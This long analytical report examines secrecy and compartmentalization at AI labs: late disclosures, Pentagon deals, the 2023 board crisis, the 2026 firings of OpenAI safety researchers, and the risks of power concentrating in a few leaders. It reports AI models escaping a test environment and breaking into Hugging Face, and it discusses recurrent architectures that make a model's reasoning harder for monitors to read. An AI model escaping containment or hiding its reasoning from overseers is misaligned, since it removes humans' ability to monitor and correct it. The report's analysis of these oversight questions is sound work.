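Staff objected soon after they learned what was happening, from Compton in Chicago and from The Intercept at Google. An AI lab's leaders therefore can't infer from a lack of complaints that employees accept a restricted project. Appointing a few trusted experts to speak for everyone else isn't enough either. Arneson could claim that the scientists had been heard because four of them sat on a panel, even though those four had rejected what many of their colleagues wanted. The route an objection takes also matters. Groves and Nichols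 controlled how the petition reached Washington, and both had reasons to want it to fail.

AI lab employees have more freedom than Szilard did. The Franck Report carried a warning that sharing it with an unauthorized person was a crime under the Espionage Act. An employee of a private company may be sued or lose valuable stock for revealing secrets, but can usually resign and criticize the company in general terms, as Poulson did. However, most staff don't know what happens inside a compartment, so this freedom is useful to them only after someone inside has revealed it.

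No AI company is fighting a declared war, either. Groves could argue that each day's delay meant more deaths, and a president who had to answer to voters was ultimately responsible for using the bomb. A chief executive who cites competition with China may be describing a real danger, but has no comparable public mandate to decide how much secrecy that danger justifies. The original danger can also pass while the work continues. Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but they finished their own after Germany had surrendered.

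Commercial competition can both discourage internal argument and strengthen it. It gives a lab a reason for secrecy even when no foreign government is interested, and executives may treat an objection as a delay that will lose them customers. But competitors also want to hire the lab's researchers, who can therefore threaten to leave in a way that Groves's physicists could not.

These cases probably make secrecy look worse than it usually is. They are well documented partly because they ended in a bombing, a military defeat and a scandal, which gave historians, inspectors and reporters a reason to look for ignored objections. Secret projects that went well, or that nobody would have objected to, leave much less to study.

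## Which capabilities and deals did lab staff or directors learn of late?

Two of OpenAI's former directors say the board got no advance notice of ChatGPT's release, and Altman told staff about a likely Pentagon agreement only hours before he announced it. Haste and poor communication explain both cases better than formal compartmentalization does. At Google, hundreds of employees learned of a similar agreement in time to oppose it, but the company still signed it.

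### ChatGPT and the outside directors

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, then a director of the nonprofit that controlled the company, said on a podcast in 2024 that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", according to Fortune (2024). She repeated the claim when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman were also on the board, so she must have meant the directors who did not run the company.

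Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quoted another former director, Shivon Zilis, saying the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point.

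Altman testified that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026). When Musk's lawyer raised the directors' accusations, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of them (Gold and Delouya, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, 2026). He did not dispute in either answer that the directors heard about ChatGPT late. The judge later dismissed Musk's claims, but those claims were about OpenAI's change from a charity into a business (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*).

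Toner considers the silence about ChatGPT part of a pattern in which Altman withheld information from the board. A more innocent explanation is that OpenAI's leaders may not have thought the product worth reporting. Bloomberg described the launch as relatively quiet, which suggests that they expected little from it. Toner wasn't surprised that nobody had told her, because she was used to the board "not being very informed", according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). Both explanations involve poor communication with directors, but ChatGPT need not have been a secret project for either to be true.

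If the directors had known, they could have asked for a delay, but they would have needed to foresee a success that OpenAI's executives apparently did not expect. They would more likely have asked what the company planned to do if millions of people started using it.

In *Under Threat of Perjury*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, which reviewed models before release. Murati knew about the model, so wider access to projects would not have protected her from a false statement. Skipping the board would have excluded the reviewers, as privacy staff were excluded from Google's Dragonfly.

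### The Q* letter

The most dramatic story about a hidden capability is too weakly supported to count. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people who said several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery was Q*, a model that could solve basic math problems. The sources said the letter was one of the developments that led the board to fire Altman that November.

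Reuters could not obtain the letter, according to NE Herald. Within days Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* reported that the board had never received it. The letter may still have existed, since one of Reuters' sources said that Murati had told employees about it. Toner later denied that a technical advance had frightened the directors, and testified that they acted because of a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

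Even if Reuters' sources were right, Q* would be a poor example of staff learning late, because the researchers in their account knew about the work, understood it well enough to be alarmed, and wrote to the board, which could fire the chief executive. Altman also said at a public event the day before his dismissal that he had been in the room for a major advance within the last few weeks, according to The Decoder. It is unclear how many of OpenAI's other employees knew about Q*.

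### A few hours' notice at OpenAI

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is a better example of a deal that staff learned of late. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, reported that Altman told an all-hands meeting on Friday, 27 February 2026, that a potential agreement was emerging, and announced it on X a few hours later. Just before the meeting, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because Anthropic would not remove its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

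OpenAI's staff already knew some of the background. The agreement extended an existing $200 million contract to classified uses, according to Newser's *Altman to OpenAI Staff*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter urging their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time. The signers could oppose such a deal in principle, but they had no terms to examine.

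Altman described some terms at the meeting. He said OpenAI would run its own safeguards and keep its models off devices such as drones. He also said the government was willing to write the company's "red lines" into the contract, including one against domestic mass surveillance. An employee who trusted this summary could reasonably have thought the surveillance question was settled.

By the following Tuesday, OpenAI was renegotiating its deal with the Pentagon. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, quoted an internal memo in which Altman wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The new terms would explicitly prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and restrict the use of commercially purchased data, such as phone location records. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies would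 need a separate contract change to use OpenAI's services. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new surveillance language a significant improvement, but said it did not address autonomous weapons.

Earlier disclosure could have improved the deal's wording, since OpenAI rewrote it within days of criticism from employees and others. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote publicly that he did not think "this deal was worth it". But customers were also switching to Claude in apparent protest, so employees were not the only source of pressure. Nothing in Altman's memo suggests that a week's notice would have led him to abandon the deal.

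The short notice was probably due mainly to haste, as Altman said. He has not said that OpenAI limited knowledge of the negotiations to selected staff, and he did mention them to the whole company before announcing the result. Haste doesn't explain why OpenAI still withheld the full contract afterwards, when some employees wanted independent lawyers to review it and share their analysis with concerned staff. OpenAI may have had legal reasons to withhold the text, but without it staff could not check the company's promises.

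### Google's staff knew in time

Google employees objected to a Pentagon deal before the company signed it. After press reports of talks about classified work, more than 600 of them wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, on 27 April 2026 to ask him to refuse. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents had signed the letter. According to The Decoder, Google signed the agreement the same day. The agreement let the Pentagon use Google's AI models for "any lawful government purpose" and committed the company to adjusting its safety filters at the government's request.

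Google described the agreement as an amendment to an existing contract, according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). The contract bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but gives Google no power to veto lawful operational decisions. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work there. A week later, DeepMind workers in Britain began a bid to form what would be the first union at a frontier lab, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026).

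The signers knew that a decision was pending and had told the chief executive their views. They lost because he disagreed or thought the contract was worth angering them. In 2018, staff protests had persuaded Google not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the military. Fortune (2026) contrasted that retreat with the leadership's refusal to yield this time. OpenAI and xAI had by then accepted similar terms, so Google may have thought that refusing would leave the work to its competitors.

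The Google employees also objected that classified work would prevent workers from knowing how the military used their technology (Quartz, 2026). The military, as the customer, would then create the compartment, which could exclude Google's executives as well as its engineers. Employees can oppose all classified work in advance, but they may never learn of a particular operation that would have strengthened their objection.

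Google withdrew from another military project in February, a $100 million Pentagon challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The withdrawal became public only in April. If the review caused it, staff with access to the project and a formal process succeeded where an open letter from 600 people had failed. Google may also have found it easier to leave a competition than to refuse an existing customer.

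### November 2023: great power and little information

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. More than 700 people threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

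The directors had kept their plan to remove Altman secret because, Platformer reported, they expected him to use enormous resources to stop them. The secrecy worked until the announcement, when they needed the support of people they had told almost nothing. Sutskever, the co-founder who helped remove Altman, had spent months gathering evidence and had written a memo to the board. The directors did not share those details with the staff, and their public explanation was too vague for anyone to assess.

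OpenAI's employees could make the company nearly worthless by leaving, and they knew whom they had to persuade, but they did not know what the board knew. A letter signed by 95% of the staff therefore showed what they wanted, but it was weak evidence that the directors had been wrong, because nearly all the signers were missing the same facts.

More information might not have changed many minds. Murati testified that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, yet she wanted him to stay because she feared OpenAI would fall apart. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Other employees could judge Altman from having worked under him, and many presumably wanted to protect their jobs and shares. But the board stayed silent, so people who might have hesitated had no reason to.

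A few people appear not to have signed, including Aschenbrenner and Jan Leike, who worked on the safety of future AI systems, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on governance and policy. Leike still called on the board to resign. These four may have weighed the same facts differently rather than known more than those who signed.

OpenAI's staff had judged Altman without the board's evidence. The new board then commissioned an investigation, which concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the Washington Post, as relayed by Transformer, employees had no way to give the investigators information confidentially. The investigators may therefore have reached their conclusion without some of the staff's evidence.

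### Pacing the Frontier

Employees can still organize around issues they can discuss without restricted information. On 28 July 2026, staff at several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The letter had 1,134 signers at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

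*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the launch-day list of signers, which includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The next day, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) relayed an estimate that the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's true share may be higher, because the estimate used staff numbers from LinkedIn, which gave Anthropic more than twice the roughly 2,500 employees it had reported in February. All three shares are still far below the 95% of November 2023.

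Dario Amodei signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize it. The letter is good evidence that staff at rival companies can agree in public on a general concern, but weak evidence that they could do so against their employers' wishes.

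Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have signed before their employers endorsed the letter, or may have wanted no attention. Others may have thought that criticizing the AI race could harm them even if their chief executive agreed with the criticism. McLaughlin and Kirsch signed by name, and the list still gave their employers as OpenAI and Google, so they had not lost their jobs by then for publicly criticizing the defense agreements.

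The signers could make their case from public facts. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited the attack in his comment on the letter. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Until then, OpenAI's leaders seem to have known no more than the rest of the company about what its models had done.

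One of the models was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated it, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant that fewer people could examine the model and dispute OpenAI's account of why it had misbehaved.

The letter's general wording helped it attract people who disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the companies must coordinate to slow down, while Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly designed attempt could do more harm than good. Nate Soares, of the research nonprofit MIRI, thought the letter played down the danger of human extinction. Thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate, because a more explicit letter would have had fewer signers.

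### The objections that remain

Siloing makes an objection harder the more its force depends on a particular document, test or date.

| Objection | What someone must know to make it | Possible for staff outside the project? |
|---|---|---|
| The industry is moving too fast | The general direction of AI progress | Yes |
| Our company should refuse classified military work | That the company might accept it | Yes, but only in time if the talks leak or leaders disclose them |
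| This contract permits surveillance that we promised to prevent | The contract's wording | Only if someone shares the text |
| This model is not safe enough to release next month | Its test results and the release date | Only if they learn both |

Leaders can more easily accept a general objection without changing anything. Altman could agree that the world needs a way to slow AI development and still release the next model on schedule, because the letter named no model or date. Someone who objects to a contract clause is harder to satisfy with general agreement. OpenAI had to change the contract's wording after critics focused on surveillance.

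Even insiders who know the details may be unable to object in public. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They could campaign for better protection without revealing their concerns, but outsiders then couldn't judge how serious those concerns were.

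Some insiders share only general conclusions from restricted work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of model training at Anthropic, said in a comment on "Pacing the Frontier" that the company's models do more of the work every month and have significantly increased its rate of progress. He didn't reveal any methods or test results. His job gives readers a reason to believe him, but a doubtful colleague would need the figures he left out.

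## What do the 2026 dismissals at OpenAI show?

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around 1 October 2026. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information or for objecting to its plans. Compartmentalization had not stopped them from objecting, because they knew enough about the model designs that worried them and could reach senior people. But model designs are among OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets, and part of the researchers' work was to discuss safety with outsiders. The security team could therefore suspect a leak in a conversation that the participants considered ordinary work.

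### Models that write down less of their reasoning

A reasoning model such as o1 writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. This made models better at math and coding and let people read some of the models' reasoning. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to read this reasoning. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which republished The Wall Street Journal's reconstruction of the case.

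By the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a frontier model passes information through perhaps 100 layers before it produces a word. If a problem needs more work than that, the model writes an intermediate result in its chain of thought and runs again with that text as input. In a recurrent design, a later layer sends information back to an earlier one instead, so the model does more work before it writes anything. This information is a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers mostly don't know how to read.

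Recurrence is attractive for the same reason as Anthropic's compute multipliers. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* gives the example of a 100-layer model that runs its layers twice. It might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model while needing less memory, making it cheaper to run.

Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such a change. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that stop people from seeing a model's chain of thought. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorized him to talk to Greenblatt about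 it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

If this is right, Balesni met all three conditions for informed dissent. OpenAI did not dispute it in its public reply to the researchers, and praised their willingness to challenge ideas. It is less clear whether he influenced anyone. OpenAI used a limited form of recurrence in Astra, the flagship model it released in September. But it had presumably settled that design before August, so his proposal could have affected only later models.

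### How much METR could see

The attack on Hugging Face in July led to a second argument. OpenAI agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models, investigate what its agents had done. OpenAI told the Journal that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak METR's main technical contact.

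METR then contracted Greenblatt to help analyze the agents' logs, and Korbak wrote to him on both OpenAI's Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was now an authorized investigator as well as an outside critic of opaque designs. Korbak could properly discuss an agent's chain of thought with him, but if Greenblatt had asked why one model wrote less than another, a full answer might have revealed part of the model's architecture. According to Financial Express, the researchers later wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies as the investigation went on, which would have made it hard to tell where permitted discussion of the chain of thought ended and disclosure of the architecture began.

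METR's report of 26 August revealed the scale of the attack, so even limited access produced important findings. But METR called the investigation "brief", and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote a week later that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" (Rep. Casar's office (2026)). OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested.

Altman had promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators much wider access. But auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in the week Balesni left, according to a statement by him that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Balesni recalled that nobody had a good answer when he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all.

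### The Astra report and the search for its source

On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026), The Information expected Astra to make limited use of the technique and its chain of thought to stay readable. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said he didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. He was more worried that OpenAI could later increase the recurrence so far that nobody could monitor a model by reading its chain of thought.

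Pachocki called the reporting "confused" and said the depth of computation in Astra and OpenAI's other frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But OpenAI acknowledged in Astra's system card, the safety document it published with the model, that monitorability had fallen substantially. Both statements can be true. Understanding AI notes that more capable models may write less down, whatever their design.

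The leaked detail soon came up in public oversight of OpenAI. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked the company how it had assessed the effect of "opaque recurrence" on its ability to oversee its agents, which the office could hardly have asked without knowing that the technique existed.

Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages to him to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

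The choice of suspects is weak evidence of retaliation. An honest investigator would look first for people who understood Astra's design and regularly talked to outsiders who cared about it, and OpenAI's reported tool for tracing leaks might well produce the same names. But a company that wanted to get rid of these critics could also have used the leak as an excuse to question them. Disappearing messages make it harder to tell which happened, because they may have contained evidence of a leak or evidence that would have cleared the researchers.

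### Two accounts of the dismissals

OpenAI first said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 8 October the researchers published a four-page letter to board members and safety committees. They denied having been The Information's source and said they had acted within the company's norms. They also asked OpenAI to let outside auditors work inside the company, keep its models monitorable and support open discussion between its researchers and other safety experts.

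OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond anything in the letter. The company said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and that it agreed with the letter about monitorability and outside assessment. The Indian Express (2026) printed the full statement.

| Question | OpenAI | The three researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI fire them? | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | They had pressed safety concerns and worked closely with outside groups |
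| What did they share? | It has not said | Nothing confidential with anyone outside the company |
| Did Signal matter? | It had not approved the app, but this was not the sole reason | Leaders cited disappearing messages, which Korbak calls basic security practice |
| Did Wang's access to an executive's email matter? | It had no problem with the access itself | This was the only reason she received |
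| Did OpenAI explain itself to them? | It generally keeps employment matters private | Only in conversation, with nothing in writing |

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reported that OpenAI told NPR the mishandling went beyond the work with an outside evaluator. Korbak says he heard only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. These complaints could refer to one leak, several minor breaches or no real breach.

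Wang's case seems to have little to do with METR. She says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting, and that she asked IT to remove that access nearly a year before the dismissals. IT didn't. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake and, by her account, told the executive within minutes. OpenAI later said it didn't object to her having access, which suggests it blamed her for something she did with it, but the company hasn't said what.

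Some facts make it less likely that OpenAI fired the three simply for speaking out. Shortly before his dismissal, Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and that he was glad to be allowed to say so. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Wang had signed "Pacing the Frontier", but Altman later endorsed the idea of pacing AI research. The company had therefore tolerated some blunt dissent. But it fired three prominent critics at the same hour and gave them different reasons, which would be a strange coincidence if their offenses were unrelated.

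Balesni has suggested a less sinister possibility. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, part of him hoped it had been "just a badly executed investigation", with paranoia and tiredness adding to the mistakes. The public facts fit this explanation about as well as they fit either side's main account.

To settle the question, an outsider would need to know what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, which rules applied at the time, and whether other employees kept their jobs after doing the same thing. OpenAI could publish the rules without discussing anyone's employment. The researchers can deny leaking, but they can't prove they didn't.

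Twenty House Democrats asked for some of this information in a letter on 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Casar, who led the letter, asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them. The lawmakers also asked whether OpenAI had fired others for raising safety concerns, and set a deadline of 13 November. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but whether that description is accurate depends on the information they requested.

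Their letter also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, the employees raised a specific and well-founded objection with the right people, who still prioritized speed.

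### A secret that is also the evidence

A new architecture is one of the algorithmic insights that RAND's 2026 study aims to help labs protect. The basic idea of a loop takes only a sentence to explain, so it could easily leak. Secrecy also has a safety rationale, because Pachocki said he was concerned about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. Telling competitors that recurrence had improved Astra could encourage them to try it.

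But someone who objects to the design also has to describe it. Balesni could argue in general terms that companies should not build models whose reasoning people cannot read. To argue that OpenAI's next model would be one of these, he would need to know how much recurrence it used and what the monitors missed in tests. An outside expert would need the same details to check his claim.

A proposal can reveal a secret even with those details removed. If an OpenAI researcher suddenly starts urging other companies to renounce recurrence, a competitor may guess that OpenAI has found it useful. This risk is a reason for OpenAI to ask researchers to get approval before such conversations, and Balesni says he had obtained it.

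The researchers also had a good reason to take the argument outside OpenAI. A company that gives up a cheaper, stronger design on its own may lose ground to one that doesn't. An agreement between companies would reduce that penalty, but someone has to discuss it with people outside the company. Balesni wrote that this work "requires talking daily to third parties". By contrast, staff who object to a clause in a Pentagon contract can ask their own executives to change it.

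Outsiders can measure some effects of a design without knowing how it works. In one independent test cited by Understanding AI, Astra had 8.6 times better odds than the next best model of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought. A company could allow more of these tests while keeping its architecture secret. The tests would help people judge an existing model, but would be much less useful for answering Shlegeris's question of how far OpenAI might take the technique next. By the time outsiders could test a future model, the company would already have paid to train it.

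Like OpenAI, Anthropic has limited what employees can share. When it agreed to let METR staff work inside the company, it told employees not to share model architectures with them, because of the risk of a leak.

### Are the remaining staff afraid?

The claim that OpenAI's staff are now afraid to speak comes mainly from the people it fired. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns, and Wang said she worried that employees would be too scared to tell auditors what was really happening. They may well have heard this from friends inside the company, but they also have an obvious interest in showing that their dismissals did harm, and nobody has published a survey of the staff.

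In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi observed that current OpenAI employees had not commented on the dismissals. Some may have been afraid to, but others may have agreed with the decision or thought it unwise to discuss an employment dispute whose facts they didn't know.

The dismissals probably still had some effect. OpenAI employees can't check the company's assurance that it fired the three for something other than dissent, and a company that had retaliated would give the same assurance. Understanding AI makes this point about staff who may soon have to decide whether to raise concerns. An employee who believes OpenAI's explanation might still stop using Signal or leave a question from METR unanswered, because they don't know what the three did wrong.

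The effect on purely internal debate is probably smaller. OpenAI said it objected to how the three handled information, and it says it will remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. An employee could reasonably conclude that it was safe to criticize Astra in a company channel but not to discuss it with an outside expert. This caution would hurt outside evaluators more than executives, because evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look.

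The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations. Clear rules would help no matter which account of the dismissals is true, because researchers could follow them without guessing and the company could cite the rule an employee had broken.

### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov

In April 2024, OpenAI had fired two other researchers over alleged leaks. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems, and Pavel Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent some time on safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* cited a report by The Information that described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had helped remove Altman the previous November. OpenAI fired the two after an internal investigation, but Silicon UK noted that it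 was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also connected his dismissal to his 2023 memo warning that China could steal OpenAI's secrets. According to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said that human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. He also said that before firing him, the company questioned him at length about his views on safety and his team's loyalty.

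This is one side of a dispute, and the memo came months before the dismissal, so it may not have been the cause. Much less is known about Izmailov, who appears in the reports only as someone accused of leaking. There is no good reason to assume he had objected to anything.

Unlike the researchers fired in 2026, Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which action it fired him for. Thezvi thinks this made the company look worse, because people could judge for themselves whether the offense was serious. OpenAI may have learned from this to say less. If so, we can infer little from its vagueness in 2026 about how strong its evidence was.

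Aschenbrenner thought OpenAI guarded its secrets too loosely, while Korbak wanted METR to see more than the company wanted to show. Yet OpenAI accused both of mishandling information, and both cases involved contact with outside researchers. This fits OpenAI's claim that the rules apply regardless of what an employee believes. It also means that almost any serious critic who asks an outside expert for advice can be accused of breaking them.

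Someone who thinks security is weak has much the same difficulty as someone who thinks a design is dangerous. To persuade anyone, Aschenbrenner had to describe what a spy could steal, and a good description would also have helped a spy. RAND's 2026 study includes a channel for security concerns at ISL2. That channel would have covered Aschenbrenner's memo to the board, but not Balesni's proposal.

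## Does siloing concentrate strategic judgment in a few leaders?

Siloing probably concentrates judgment to some extent, because it can leave a lab's leaders as the only people able to combine what separate teams know. Those leaders already had the power to decide before the restrictions, so siloing isn't the source of that power. Some researchers fear a much worse outcome, in which a handful of people alone control AI systems far stronger than anyone else's, but that is a forecast. Nobody has measured how much siloing has changed any lab's decisions.

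### How judgment could move upwards

In the imaginary lab from the discussion of leaks, 2,000 staff are split into 100 groups of 20, each with its own secret, and ten executives know all 100 secrets. Many strategic questions depend on two secrets at once. For example, one team may have found a cheaper training method, while another has found that more training gives a model a dangerous skill. The 100 secrets form 4,950 possible pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2), and only the executives know both secrets in any pair. In an open lab, any employee could examine any pair, though most would never bother. Under RAND's ISL5 rule that nobody may belong to two compartments, nobody could examine a pair.

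The executives who make strategic decisions usually also choose who gets read in to a project, or appoint the people who choose. Suppose 40% of the staff would oppose a project if they knew about it. A random group of 20 would include about eight opponents. A leader who chose 20 people for their skill and enthusiasm might end up with only one or two, without meaning to exclude anyone, and those few might ask to leave. The leader could then infer little from the group's agreement about what the rest of the staff would have thought.

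Internal deployment gives the people with access to a model a better tool as well as more information. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite Anthropic's report that its staff were on average four times as productive with its Mythos Preview model. If only 50 people at a lab could use such a model, they could do the work of 200 colleagues without it, including arguing for their own plans. But Anthropic said Mythos was "widely used internally" late in its development, so this advantage was not confined to a few leaders.

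Automation could reduce the number of people a lab has to tell. A lab must explain at least part of a method to the researchers who develop it, but it could give the same work to an AI system and tell almost nobody. Labs already give AI some of this work. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that its research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Researchers were still involved, so the example doesn't show that OpenAI told fewer people about its work.

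Automation could weaken employees' bargaining power too. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, they had leverage because the company needed them to build its models. The threat would matter much less if AI systems could do their jobs.

### Three warnings from April 2025

Three organizations warned in the same month of 2025 that siloing could concentrate strategic judgment in a few leaders. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, distinguishes models available to a whole company from those available only to certain teams or a few leaders. In the narrowest case, the chief executive has access but the board does not. The paper imagines an executive and a few trusted researchers who get unrestricted use of a new model and gradually turn it to their own ends. An ordinary abuse of corporate power needs many helpers,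 any of whom might object or keep records, but this one would need very few.

Stix and colleagues also estimate how quickly such a group could pull ahead. They assume that better algorithms bring a roughly threefold gain in efficiency each year. If AI researchers raised that to ninefold, the company would make a normal year's progress in six months, since two threefold gains make a ninefold one. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but it is a doubling. Tripling the rate would bring a 27-fold gain each year, and a normal year's progress would take four months. Either way, a board that met every three months would meet only once or twice in that time.

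Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, hacking and planning strategy. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, whereas AI systems might obey one person. Forethought expects companies to give fewer employees access to their models as the models become more dangerous and as AI replaces the researchers who now need to use them. A chief executive could escape the restrictions on everyone else, for example by arguing that monitoring would slow their work. Forethought says all of this depends on AI being much more capable than it was in 2025.

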